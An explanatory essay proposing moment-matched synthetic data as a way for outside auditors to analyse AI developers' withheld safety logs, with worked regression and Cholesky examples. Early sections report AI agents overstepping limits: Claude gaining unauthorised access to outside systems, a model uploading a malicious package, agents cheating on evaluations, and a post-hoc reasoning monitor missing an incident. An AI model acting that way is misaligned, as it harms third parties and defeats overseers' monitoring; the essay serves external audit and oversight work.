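# Moment-matched synthetic data for outside audits of AI developers' confidential safety logs

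## What would an auditor ask of a developer's safety logs, and why are the records withheld?

Moment-matched synthetic data are artificial records whose averages, spreads and correlations equal those of a real dataset. A researcher who isn't allowed to see the real records can analyse the artificial ones instead, and some kinds of analysis give exactly the same result. Researchers have tested the method almost entirely on hospital data, which is withheld to protect patients' privacy.

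Moment matching could also help outsiders scrutinise AI companies. A developer keeps safety logs, which are tables of evaluation runs, monitored sessions or incidents, with one row per event. An auditor, meaning any person or body outside the developer who tests its safety claims, would like to analyse those tables but often lacks record-level access, which is permission to see individual rows and not only totals and averages. With moment matching, the developer would hand over about a page of summary statistics, and the auditor would build an artificial log from them and analyse that. Safety logs differ from hospital records, above all in how rare the important events can be, so a good result on patient data is little more than a reason to try the method on safety logs.

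### Few incidents, very many sessions

A safety log is built from transcripts, which are full records of what a model wrote and did during a test or a working session. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a sense of the quantities in September 2026, when it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

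Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and turned up three of the incidents. It missed a batch of transcripts that staff came across in August, while they were assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and that batch contained the fourth. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the count stayed at four. The four incidents comprised seven separate runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. (Milder cases may well exist, since Anthropic was looking for events of similar or worse severity.)

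Public collections of incidents are much smaller. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software, clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from documents Anthropic and OpenAI published, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR looked quickly through more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating and chose the 18 it found most interesting. That is a sensible way to collect instructive cases, but the list can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur because it omits sessions in which nothing went wrong. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

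*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect data on accidents and near-misses, which supports both reviews of single cases and analysis of the aggregate. These two uses require different access. An investigator who wants to know why one agent misbehaved needs its transcript, and probably the model as well. METR has asked for that kind of access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Summary statistics would not help such an investigator, but they could help an auditor who wants to know which conditions make incidents more frequent or more severe, a question for which uneventful sessions matter as much as incidents.

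A person or a model also has to decide what counts as an incident. METR sorts its cases into four tiers of severity by the level of oversight that would have caught or stopped them, and a Claude model then places each case within its tier. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the incident it considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A log that relied on that monitor alone would show no incident for this session.

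### An invented log and two questions

A made-up example will make the rest easier to follow. Suppose a developer has logged 200,000 sessions in which its agents worked on tasks, and has confirmed incidents in 50 of them. Each session has one row, with these columns:

| Column | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Severity score | 0 (nothing untoward) to 10 (serious real-world harm) |
| Incident flag | 1 if the developer confirmed an incident, otherwise 0 |
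| Tool calls | How many times the model ran a command, opened a web page or used other software |
| Session length | Minutes from start to finish |
| Autonomy level | 1 (a person approves every step) to 5 (nobody looks until the end) |
| Network access | 1 if the model could reach the internet, otherwise 0 |
| Model version | A, B or C |

An auditor might first ask whether severity rises with autonomy. Comparing average severity at each autonomy level will not settle it, because the most autonomous sessions are probably also the longest and the likeliest to have network access. A linear regression deals with this by predicting a numerical outcome as a weighted sum of other variables:

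severity = b₀ + b₁ × autonomy + b₂ × tool calls + b₃ × length + b₄ × network + b₅ × (version B) + b₆ × (version C) + error

Here "version B" is 1 if the session used version B and 0 otherwise, and "version C" is coded the same way, so both weights measure a difference from version A. The fitted weights are the ones that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If b₁ were 0.3, then among sessions that match in every other column, one step up the autonomy scale would go with a severity score 0.3 points higher.

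The other question is whether version C causes fewer incidents than version B, as a developer might claim. Suppose incidents halved after the switch, but the developer also cut off network access for most sessions that month. The network restriction may explain the whole drop. The auditor would therefore want to compare B and C in sessions with the same network access, autonomy and length. The usual tool is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an incident occurs.

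Sometimes a developer can avoid the problem by running an experiment. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These percentages can be compared directly because every model faced the same set-up. In logs of ordinary work, the set-up is rarely the same for every model, so the auditor has to adjust for the differences statistically.

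### Why developers keep the rows to themselves

The most familiar reason for withholding the records is users' privacy. Customer sessions contain whatever the customers typed, and a detailed enough row can identify a person even after the developer removes the name. Developers can worry about this even when they share groups of conversations rather than single ones. When outside partners used Anthropic's Insights system, which sorts usage of Claude into clusters, the company's staff read every cluster output before sharing it to check for risks to privacy and safety. They shared most of the outputs about misuse and redacted only those that described how users had got around the company's controls.

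That redaction suggests a separate concern about security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute or training. A safety log could raise both problems, since attackers would be interested in which attacks got past a safeguard, and competitors in how long an unreleased model can work unaided.

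Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They think companies can probably manage such risks with technical safeguards and with practices from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire. If they are right, developers choose to withhold some records because sharing them safely would be expensive or inconvenient. Moment matching would then be an alternative to reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements, but not always the better option.

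### What auditors get today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. It recommends Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI in general. It proposes Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. An audit that relies on statistics the developer computed by itself would rank near the bottom of this scale, however precise its output looked.

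Two of their other recommendations support the idea, though. They want auditors to define their own metrics instead of checking the ones a company has picked, and a set of moments lets an auditor choose among many regressions. They also suggest that auditors receive analyses of material too sensitive to share directly, and moment matching is one way to provide them.

The access levels in Charnock and colleagues' paper describe what an outsider gets when testing a model for dangerous capabilities. At AL1, the evaluator can query the model and read its output, and gets minimal background information. AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information. AL3 gives full access to the internals, the ability to retrain the model and comprehensive information. The paper also treats time as a dimension of access, and notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with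 Claude Sonnet 4.5. A safety log would count as information about the model, a category that already includes internal evaluation results, so an evaluator could have extensive access to the model itself without seeing the log.

The terms of METR's engagements in 2026 differed considerably. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers METR's pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. By then Anthropic had begun to give a METR team what it calls employee-like access. It had also agreed to an extendable eight-week investigation of the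 four cybersecurity incidents, in which METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question staff whom the company had allowed to share confidential information.

The most revealing case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked with Anthropic's researchers, although the company could turn down individual requests. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Readers got a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

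A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

An auditor who can read the real rows has little use for artificial ones. People without that access might want them, such as a parliamentary committee, a second auditor, or an academic who doubts the first auditor's analysis and would like to rerun it with different assumptions. The METR episode also counts somewhat against the proposal. Anthropic's stated worry was about information that could speed up its competitors, and an average can do that about as well as a raw record. A developer that redacts benchmark results may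 also redact a table of covariances.

### What the law adds

Several laws now require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time,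 but doesn't specify what that means.

An incident report is a notice to a regulator that something happened, and it doesn't give an auditor data to analyse. Fifty such reports from the invented developer would describe the 50 flagged sessions but omit the other 199,950, which are needed to work out whether autonomy or network access made any difference. A duty to undergo an audit would be more useful, but the auditor and the developer would still have to agree on which records the auditor may see, and in what form.

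### The statistics behind the proposal

Two of the invented log's columns record tool calls and severity scores. Four of its sessions had 10, 20, 30 and 40 tool calls, with severity scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5 respectively. The means are 25 tool calls and a severity score of 2.5.

The variance measures spread and is the average squared difference from the mean. For tool calls the differences are −15, −5, 5 and 15, so the variance is 125. The covariance measures whether two columns move together. It is the average, across sessions, of the difference from the mean in one column times the difference from the mean in the other. Here it is 15, which is positive because sessions with more tool calls tended to have higher severity.

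These are all moments, which are averages of powers or products of variables. The mean has order one because it averages the values themselves. Variance and covariance have order two because they average squares and products of two values. A moment that involves two or more variables, such as covariance, is called a joint moment.

In a regression with a single predictor, the slope is the covariance divided by the predictor's variance. Here it is 15 / 125 = 0.12, so ten more tool calls go with 1.2 more points of severity. Four sessions are very little evidence, however. The standard error estimates how much the slope would typically vary across fresh samples of the same size. The squared gaps between the actual and predicted scores add up to 1.8. Dividing by the number of sessions minus the two estimated quantities, slope and intercept, gives 1.8 / 2 = 0.9. Dividing that by the sum of squared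 differences in tool calls gives 0.9 / 500 = 0.0018, and the square root of this is the standard error, about 0.042.

Synthetic data are records that somebody generates to stand in for real ones. Moment-matched synthetic data, which many papers call pseudo-data, have chosen moments equal to those of the original. For the four sessions one can make such records by hand:

| Tool calls | Real severity | Artificial severity |
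|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 4 |

No artificial session matches a real one, but the artificial data have the same mean severity (2.5), variance of severity (2.25) and covariance between severity and tool calls (15). The regression again gives a slope of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.042. For linear regression, this match follows from algebra that also holds for 200,000 rows and any number of predictors. However, the worst real session scored 5 and the worst artificial one scores 4, so an auditor who cared mainly about the worst case would get the wrong answer.

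The proposal itself then has three steps:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the columns and the planned analyses. The developer computes the required moments from the real log and hands them over with the number of rows.
2. The auditor generates artificial records that have exactly those moments.
3. The auditor runs the regressions on the artificial records with ordinary statistical software, as if they were the log.

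If means, variances and covariances are enough, the invented log can be reduced from 1.4 million entries to at most 45 numbers: eight means, eight variances, 28 covariances and the row count, with model version taking up two yes-or-no columns. Anthropic's vetted clusters are similar in that outsiders get a summary instead of the conversations, but descriptions of clusters are better suited to questions about what people do with Claude than to questions about what raises the risk of an incident. The 45 numbers are enough for the question about autonomy and severity but not, in general, for the question about versions B and C, because a logistic regression depends on more of the log than its means and covariances.

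## Why can artificial records reproduce a linear regression exactly?

A linear regression depends on the data only through certain sums over all the records, so two datasets with the same sums give the same regression. Five records are enough to show it:

| Record | Real x | Real y | Artificial x | Artificial y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.764 | 1.211 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5.236 | 4.789 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.342 |
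| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.658 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Here x is the autonomy level and y is the severity score. No artificial record matches a real one, but in both datasets x and y each have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2. The slope is therefore 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 in both, the intercept is 3 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.6, and the standard error of the slope is 0.346.

(These variances and covariances divide by one less than the number of records, as most statistical software does. For the four sessions earlier, the divisor was the number of records itself. The divisor cancels out of the slope, but the auditor still has to know which one the developer used.)

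### The sums a regression needs

Write the predictors as a table X, with one row per record and a first column of ones, which supplies the intercept. Write the outcomes as a single column y, and let X′ stand for X with its rows and columns swapped. The coefficients that minimize the squared errors are

b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

Each entry of X′X is the sum, over all records, of one predictor times another or times itself. Each entry of X′y is the sum, over all records, of a predictor times the outcome. The formula uses the individual values only to compute these sums.

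Calculating the standard errors requires only one more number, y′y, the sum of the squared outcomes. The squared errors of the fitted line add up to y′y − b′X′y. Dividing this sum by n − p, the number of records minus the number of coefficients, gives the residual variance s². The ordinary standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of s²(X′X)⁻¹.

All these sums fit into one table, the Gram matrix. Both versions of the five records have this one:

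| | Constant | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| **x** | 15 | 55 | 53 |
| **y** | 15 | 53 | 55 |

The squared errors add up to 55 − (0.6 × 15 + 0.8 × 53) = 3.6, so s² is 3.6 / 3 = 1.2. The standard error, 0.346, is then calculated in the same way as for the four sessions.

A developer could hand over either the Gram matrix or the means, covariances and number of records, because each determines the other. For instance, the sum of x times y is (n − 1) times the covariance plus n times the product of the two means, or 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 × 3 = 53. For the invented log of 200,000 sessions, the Gram matrix has nine rows and nine columns, one for the constant and eight for the variables. Because it is symmetric, it contains 45 different numbers, the same count as before.

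Lee, Brown and Ryan showed in 2017 that X′X and X′y are enough to calculate the coefficients of a linear regression. *Linear mixed modelling of federated data* (Limpoco, Faes and Hens, 2024) extends this to the residual variance and shows how to calculate all the required sums from means, covariances and sample size. The paper uses hospital data, but this part is algebra, so it applies to a safety log without further testing.

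### Sufficiency and likelihood

There is a more general way to put this, in terms of likelihood. The likelihood is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) of the observed data, seen as a function of a model's unknown parameters. The standard regression model assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same variance, σ², for every record. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

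−(n/2) ln(2πσ²) − (1/(2σ²)) × Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ′b)²

where xᵢ′b is the model's prediction for record i. The data come in only through the last sum, which expands to y′y − 2b′X′y + b′X′Xb. So the Gram matrix, which includes n, fixes the likelihood of every possible line, and not only the position of the best one. Take the line y = x, which is not the best fit. It misses the real outcomes by 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0, and the artificial ones by 0.447, −0.447, 1.342, −1.342 and 0. The squares add up to 4 in both cases.

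Anything an auditor computes from the likelihood will therefore also be the same for the real and artificial records. This includes confidence intervals, tests of one model against a simpler one, and the AIC, a score for choosing between models that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. A Bayesian analysis with the same prior will also give the same posterior.

Statisticians call summaries with this property sufficient statistics, because they contain all the information in the data about the model's parameters. Limpoco and colleagues justify using artificial records with two principles from a standard textbook by Casella and Berger. The sufficiency principle is that conclusions about a parameter should depend on the data only through its sufficient statistics. The likelihood principle is that two samples with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. Limpoco and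 colleagues infer from this that it doesn't matter what distribution the artificial sample came from.

A linear regression gives the same coefficients and ordinary standard errors on the artificial records as on the confidential ones because it applies the same arithmetic to the same sums. This is true whether or not the auditor accepts the likelihood principle, which statisticians have debated for decades.

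The regression results match even when the model is wrong. Suppose severity scores are mostly zero and vary far more at high autonomy than at low. The bell-curve model then fails, so the Gram matrix no longer contains all the relevant information in the log, and the ordinary standard errors may be badly off. The artificial log will reproduce those bad standard errors exactly. With the real log, an analyst could plot the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes) and might notice the problem. Plotting the artificial residuals would not help, because they differ from the real ones. In the five-record example, the real residuals are 0.6, −1.2, 1, −0.8 and 0.4, while three of the artificial ones are exactly zero and the other two are 1.342 and −1.342.

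### How to build the records

For a single column the job is easy. Generate any random numbers, subtract their mean, divide by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), multiply by the standard deviation you want and add the mean you want. With several columns, the covariances have to come out right as well. Limpoco and colleagues do it like this:

1. Draw a table of random numbers with as many rows as the real log and one column per variable, including the outcome. Any distribution will do.
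2. Subtract each column's mean, so that every column averages exactly zero.
3. Remove the covariances that the random numbers happen to have, so that the columns are exactly uncorrelated and each has a variance of one.
4. Impose the covariances of the real log.
5. Add the means of the real log.

Steps 3 and 4 use the Cholesky factor, which works as a kind of square root of a covariance matrix. It is a table L, with zeros above the diagonal, for which LL′ equals the covariance matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of the random numbers' own factor strips out their covariances, and multiplying by the real log's factor puts in the right ones. As a formula, each artificial record is

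m + L(real) × L(random)⁻¹ × (r − r̄)

where r is a row of random numbers, r̄ is the average row and m holds the means of the real log.

This procedure produced the artificial records in the five-record example, except that the starting numbers were not random. The first column was −1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second was 0, 0, 1, −1, 0. Both average zero and they are uncorrelated, but each has a variance of 0.5, so step 3 multiplies them by 1.414. The Cholesky factor of the target covariance matrix has the rows (1.581, 0) and (1.265, 0.949). Before the means are added, the new x is 1.581 times the scaled first column, and the new y is 1.265 times the scaled first column plus 0.949 times the scaled second. The first column gives y the right covariance with x, and the second adds the rest of its variance. With the mean of 3 added, the first record has x = 3 − 1.581 × 1.414 = 0.764 and y = 3 − 1.265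 × 1.414 = 1.211.

Step 3 makes the match exact by correcting for chance correlations between the random columns. These are never perfectly zero, and a correlation of about 0.002 is normal even with 200,000 rows. The software package that *PSInference* (2025) describes skips this correction. It plugs the sample means and covariances into a bell-curve model and draws a random dataset from it. Regression results differ slightly with each draw, typically by about one standard error from the real estimate, and the analyst needs special formulas to allow for the extra noise. *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025) applies the exact correction, under the name "whiten-recolor", to records from an AI generator, so that the second moments of their predictors match those of the original data.

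The Cholesky method fails if the covariance matrix is not positive definite, which happens when some column never varies or when the other columns determine it completely. Safety logs could easily have this problem. If the developer included a column for version A as well as B and C, the three would always add up to 1, and in a batch of sessions without internet access the network column would be constant. An eigendecomposition avoids the failure by breaking the covariance matrix down into uncorrelated directions, each with its own variance, called an eigenvalue. The auditor scales fresh uncorrelated columns by the square roots of the eigenvalues and rotates them back to the original variables. A direction with no variance is multiplied by zero. The mvrnorm function in the R package MASS works this way, but the user has to switch on its "empirical" option, or it will draw an ordinary random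 sample. It also stops with an error when there are fewer records than variables, so Limpoco and colleagues had to modify the code.

Rounding is a smaller problem, at least in hospital data. When Limpoco and colleagues rounded their summary statistics to two decimal places, the estimates changed only from the third decimal place on. I expect rounding to change the estimates more with a safety log.

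The incident flag in the invented log has a mean of 0.00025 and a variance of about the same size, so rounding to two decimal places would turn both into zero and the synthetic data would contain no incidents. The developer can avoid this by sending the sums, which are counts for a yes-or-no column, at full precision.

### Where the method came from

Artificial records are an older idea than moment matching. Drechsler and Haensch (2024), in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, trace it to Donald Rubin, who proposed it in 1993 while commenting on another article. Rubin had developed multiple imputation, a technique that fills in each missing survey answer several times with draws from a statistical model. He suggested treating everyone who was not in the survey as missing, imputing their answers too, and publishing samples from the imputed population. Roderick Little proposed a milder version that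 replaces only the sensitive values. (A method from 1985 came earlier still. It drew new values for each variable separately and then put them in the same rank order as the originals, to preserve the relationships between variables.)

Statisticians needed another ten years to work out how to combine the results from several synthetic copies. In 1997, before they had done so, the US Federal Reserve Board replaced the monetary values most likely to identify people in its Survey of Consumer Finances.

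Rubin's records are random draws from a model of the data, so analyzing them gives approximately the right answer if the model is good. Moment matching uses no such model and instead makes chosen statistics of the artificial records exactly equal to those of the real data. *Fast Generation of Accurate Synthetic Microdata* (Mateo-Sanz, Martínez-Ballesté and Domingo-Ferrer, 2004) describes a method of this kind for continuous variables. It preserves the covariance matrix exactly, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of records.

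*A Moment Matching Approach for Generating Synthetic Data*, published in the journal Big Data, uses a more laborious method. It selects artificial records whose moments match those of the real records up to a chosen order, using linear and integer programming, which find the best solution under a set of constraints. This method can handle yes-or-no and categorical columns, for which the Cholesky method produces impossible values such as 0.37. In tests on data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease, moments were matched up to order four. The confidence intervals from the artificial data always contained the original estimates, both for logistic regression and for a standard model of survival times. This is a weaker result than identical estimates, because a wide interval can contain many values. Results were less stable for methods such as nearest neighbours,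 which do not assume a particular formula.

Medical researchers then developed the exact version while working on a different problem. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, but most published studies report only the mean, standard deviation and size of each group of patients. Papadimitropoulou, Stijnen and colleagues (2019), in *One‐stage random effects meta‐analysis using linear mixed models*, used these figures to create artificial patients. They point out that the starting values can be arbitrary, even a single 1 followed by zeros. One study in their data reports a control group of 26 people with a mean blood iron level of 114 and a standard deviation of 25. Starting from a 1 and 25 zeros, the method gives one person a level of about 237 and the other 25 people a level of about 109. These values are unrealistic, but they have the right mean and standard deviation, and the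 analysis gives the same result. In 3,000 simulated meta-analyses, the artificial and original patients gave identical results every time.

Their method compared two groups with no other predictors, partly because published studies seldom report covariances. A follow-up, *Meta-analysis of continuous outcomes*, added patients' measurements from before treatment. Limpoco and colleagues, in Statistics in Medicine, noted that a hospital could supply the whole covariance matrix on request, which allows any number of predictors. They obtained identical estimates from real and artificial data in a test on 15,068 patient records from 70 clinics. An AI developer is in the same position as the hospital, since it holds the rows and can compute any covariances it agrees to share. Limpoco's 2026 thesis, *Statistical modeling of federated data through sufficient statistics*, extends the approach to other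 outcomes, including yes-or-no ones, which require higher moments. It also compresses the artificial data by weighting each record by the number of times it counts, so a large log would not need an equally large copy.

### Does the auditor need artificial records at all?

If the regression formula uses only the Gram matrix, the auditor could put that matrix straight into the formula instead of generating artificial records. For a linear regression, this takes a few lines of code. For mixed models, in which the intercept or slopes may differ between groups, Luo and colleagues showed in 2022 how to write the likelihood directly in terms of each group's summary statistics. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) builds on that work without generating any records. Limpoco and colleagues accept that their alternative to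 Luo's approach is not necessarily better.

Artificial records are practical because almost all statistical software takes one row per observation as input. Once the auditor has rows, the usual commands for fitting, comparing and correcting models work unchanged, in programs that thousands of people have already debugged. Papadimitropoulou and colleagues fitted 12 different models to each of their two datasets this way, in standard software. The advantage is slight for one plain regression and grows with the complexity of the model. An auditor could also calculate the regression both from the formula and from the artificial log, since a disagreement would reveal a mistake in the code.

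*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) raises a broader objection to synthetic data. If the data holder and the user both know in advance which quantities the user wants, the holder could share those results or summary statistics instead. This objection largely applies to moment matching, because the developer shares only summary statistics. But the two sides only have to agree on the columns, not on every regression. With severity as the outcome, the seven other columns of the invented log allow 127 sets of predictors. The auditor can try all of them to see whether the effect of autonomy depends on which controls are in the model, without going back to the developer or revealing which result looked suspicious.

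The artificial records add no information to the 45 agreed numbers, because everything else in them comes from the auditor's random numbers. This is easy to forget when the table looks realistic, and filtering is probably the most tempting mistake. If an auditor keeps only the records with x of at least 3, the slope in the real five-record data drops to 0.5, while in the artificial data it stays at 0.8. Matching the moments of the full datasets does not guarantee that their subsets match. An auditor who wants a separate regression for sessions with network access has to ask for the moments of those sessions.

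As a simple precaution, auditors can build several artificial logs from random numbers with different distributions, some bell-shaped and some skewed, and run every analysis on each log. Any result that changes between logs depends on something the developer's statistics did not determine.

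## Which statistics must the developer share for which analysis?

With the means, covariances and number of rows, an auditor can run any linear regression on the columns the developer included. Most other analyses need further statistics, which only the developer can compute because they depend on features of the real rows that the artificial rows don't share.

| Analysis | What the developer must share | Match with the real log |
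|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with ordinary standard errors | Means, variances, covariances and number of rows | Exact |
| Linear regression with interactions, squares or logarithms | The same, with each product, square or logarithm as a column of its own | Exact |
| Standard errors robust to unequal variance | Joint moments up to order four, or one extra table for each planned regression | Exact |
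| Standard errors robust to correlation within clusters | Order-two sums for every cluster | Exact for the simpler versions |
| Linear models whose intercept or slopes differ between groups | Means, covariances and number of rows for every group | Exact |
| Yes-or-no outcome, categorical predictors only | A count for each combination of predictors and outcome | Exact |
| Yes-or-no outcome, any continuous predictor | Moments up to about order three | Approximate |
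| Any analysis of a subset chosen after the release | New statistics for that subset | None without a second release |

The entry for models that differ between groups follows from the likelihood formula in *DLMM as a lossless one-shot algorithm* (Luo, Islam and colleagues, 2022). Counts are enough for a yes-or-no outcome with categorical predictors because sessions in the same combination of categories are interchangeable. Logistic regression with a continuous predictor has no exact summary of this kind, but *Federated mixed effects logistic regression based on one-time shared summary statistics* (Limpoco, Faes and Hens, 2024) approximates one with higher moments.

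### Interactions, squares and logarithms

An interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on another. Covariances can miss it completely. Let x₁ be 1 for sessions with network access and −1 for those without, let x₂ be 1 for model version C and −1 for version B, and let y be severity relative to the average. Suppose the log contains four kinds of session in equal numbers:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ × x₂ | y |
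|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Version C is worse than B with network access and better without it. But x₁, x₂ and y each average zero, and the covariance between any two of them is zero. A regression of y on x₁ and x₂ therefore gives both a slope of zero and explains none of the variation. The real log would give the same result, but an analyst with the real rows could then try the product of x₁ and x₂. In artificial data matched only on covariances, the product would show no effect either, apart from chance.

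If the developer includes x₁ × x₂ as its own column, that column has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with y, so its slope is 1 and the fit is perfect. This covariance is the average of x₁ × x₂ × y, a joint moment of order three of the original columns, so no table of their order-two moments contains it.

An extra column adds few numbers to the release. In the invented log of 200,000 sessions, it adds at most ten (a mean, a variance and eight covariances), which raises the total from 45 to 55. The auditor has to use the column as delivered. Most statistical software can multiply the two variables itself, but the product of the two artificial columns is not the same as the artificial product column, and a regression that used the software's product would give the wrong answer without warning.

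Squares work the same way, but logarithms don't. The logarithm of session length is not a power or product of anything in the log, so its exact mean generally can't be calculated from any finite list of moments of session length. Limpoco and colleagues ask data providers for squared and logarithmic versions of the numeric variables and for the two-way interactions. They also suggest that these columns can help check the model. An auditor can't plot the real residuals, but if adding the square of autonomy improves the fit a lot, the relationship probably isn't a straight line.

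For the invented log, suppose the auditor wants every two-way interaction among the predictors of severity, the squares of autonomy, tool calls and length, and the logarithms of tool calls and length (adding one to tool calls first, since some sessions have none). These terms add 19 columns, and the developer would have to share up to 406 numbers.

### Standard errors when the spread varies

When severity varies more in some sessions than in others, for example more at high autonomy than at low, the coefficients are still sound but ordinary standard errors can be badly wrong. Robust standard errors account for this.

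To derive them, write the model as y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true coefficients and ε the errors. Putting this into the regression formula gives

b − β = (X′X)⁻¹X′ε

so the variance of b is (X′X)⁻¹ X′ΩX (X′X)⁻¹. Here Ω is a table with each record's error variance on the diagonal and, if the errors are independent, zeros everywhere else. If all the variances equal σ², the expression shrinks to the ordinary σ²(X′X)⁻¹. If they differ, the analyst estimates each one by the squared residual eᵢ², which gives

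(X′X)⁻¹ (Σ eᵢ² xᵢxᵢ′) (X′X)⁻¹

Statisticians call this a sandwich, with the middle term as the "meat". The order-two release supplies the two outer terms. For the middle one, write the residual as eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ′b and expand the square. The entry for predictors j and k is

Σ yᵢ²xᵢⱼxᵢₖ − 2 Σ yᵢ(xᵢ′b)xᵢⱼxᵢₖ + Σ (xᵢ′b)²xᵢⱼxᵢₖ

Each term in the first sum is the squared outcome times two predictors. Each term in the second is the outcome times three predictors, since xᵢ′b is a weighted sum of predictors, and each term in the third is a product of four predictors. These are joint moments of order four, or lower where one of the predictors is the constant. The auditor therefore needs third and fourth joint moments, including ones that involve the outcome.

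Limpoco and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an appendix, but they misprint the middle term as an inverse, (X′WX)⁻¹, where W holds the squared residuals. Their expansion of the sum is correct. Code that used the inverse would give standard errors that shrink as the residuals grow.

In the five-record example, where the auditor skips the higher moments, the ordinary standard error of the slope is 0.346 in both the real and the artificial data. The robust standard error is 0.204 in the real data but exactly zero in the artificial data, because the only two artificial records whose x differs from the average lie on the fitted line.

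A standard error of zero is obviously suspicious, but the mistake is much harder to spot with 200,000 rows. Suppose 10,000 sessions had network access and their severity scores have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.1 for the other 190,000. In a regression of severity on network access alone, the ordinary standard error is 0.0025, while the robust standard error computed from the real rows is 0.010. If the two groups' mean scores differed by 0.01 points, the difference would be four ordinary standard errors from zero but only one robust standard error from zero.

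On the artificial log, the robust standard error would also come out at about 0.0025, close to the ordinary one. When the auditor builds the records with the Cholesky method and puts severity last, the artificial residuals are the final column of random numbers after cleaning and rescaling. The auditor drew that column independently of the others, so its spread is unrelated to network access. An auditor could easily take the agreement between the two standard errors as evidence that unequal variance is no problem. Repeating the exercise with random numbers from other distributions won't expose the mistake, since their spread would be unrelated to network access too.

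In this example, the developer could fix the problem by sharing one more number, the sum of squared severity scores over the sessions with network access. In general, the auditor can ask for all the moments up to order four and put them into the formula. (The Cholesky method cannot match moments beyond order two.) The developer can share far fewer numbers if the auditor names the regression in advance and the developer computes the middle term. For the severity regression, which has seven coefficients, this takes only 28 numbers.

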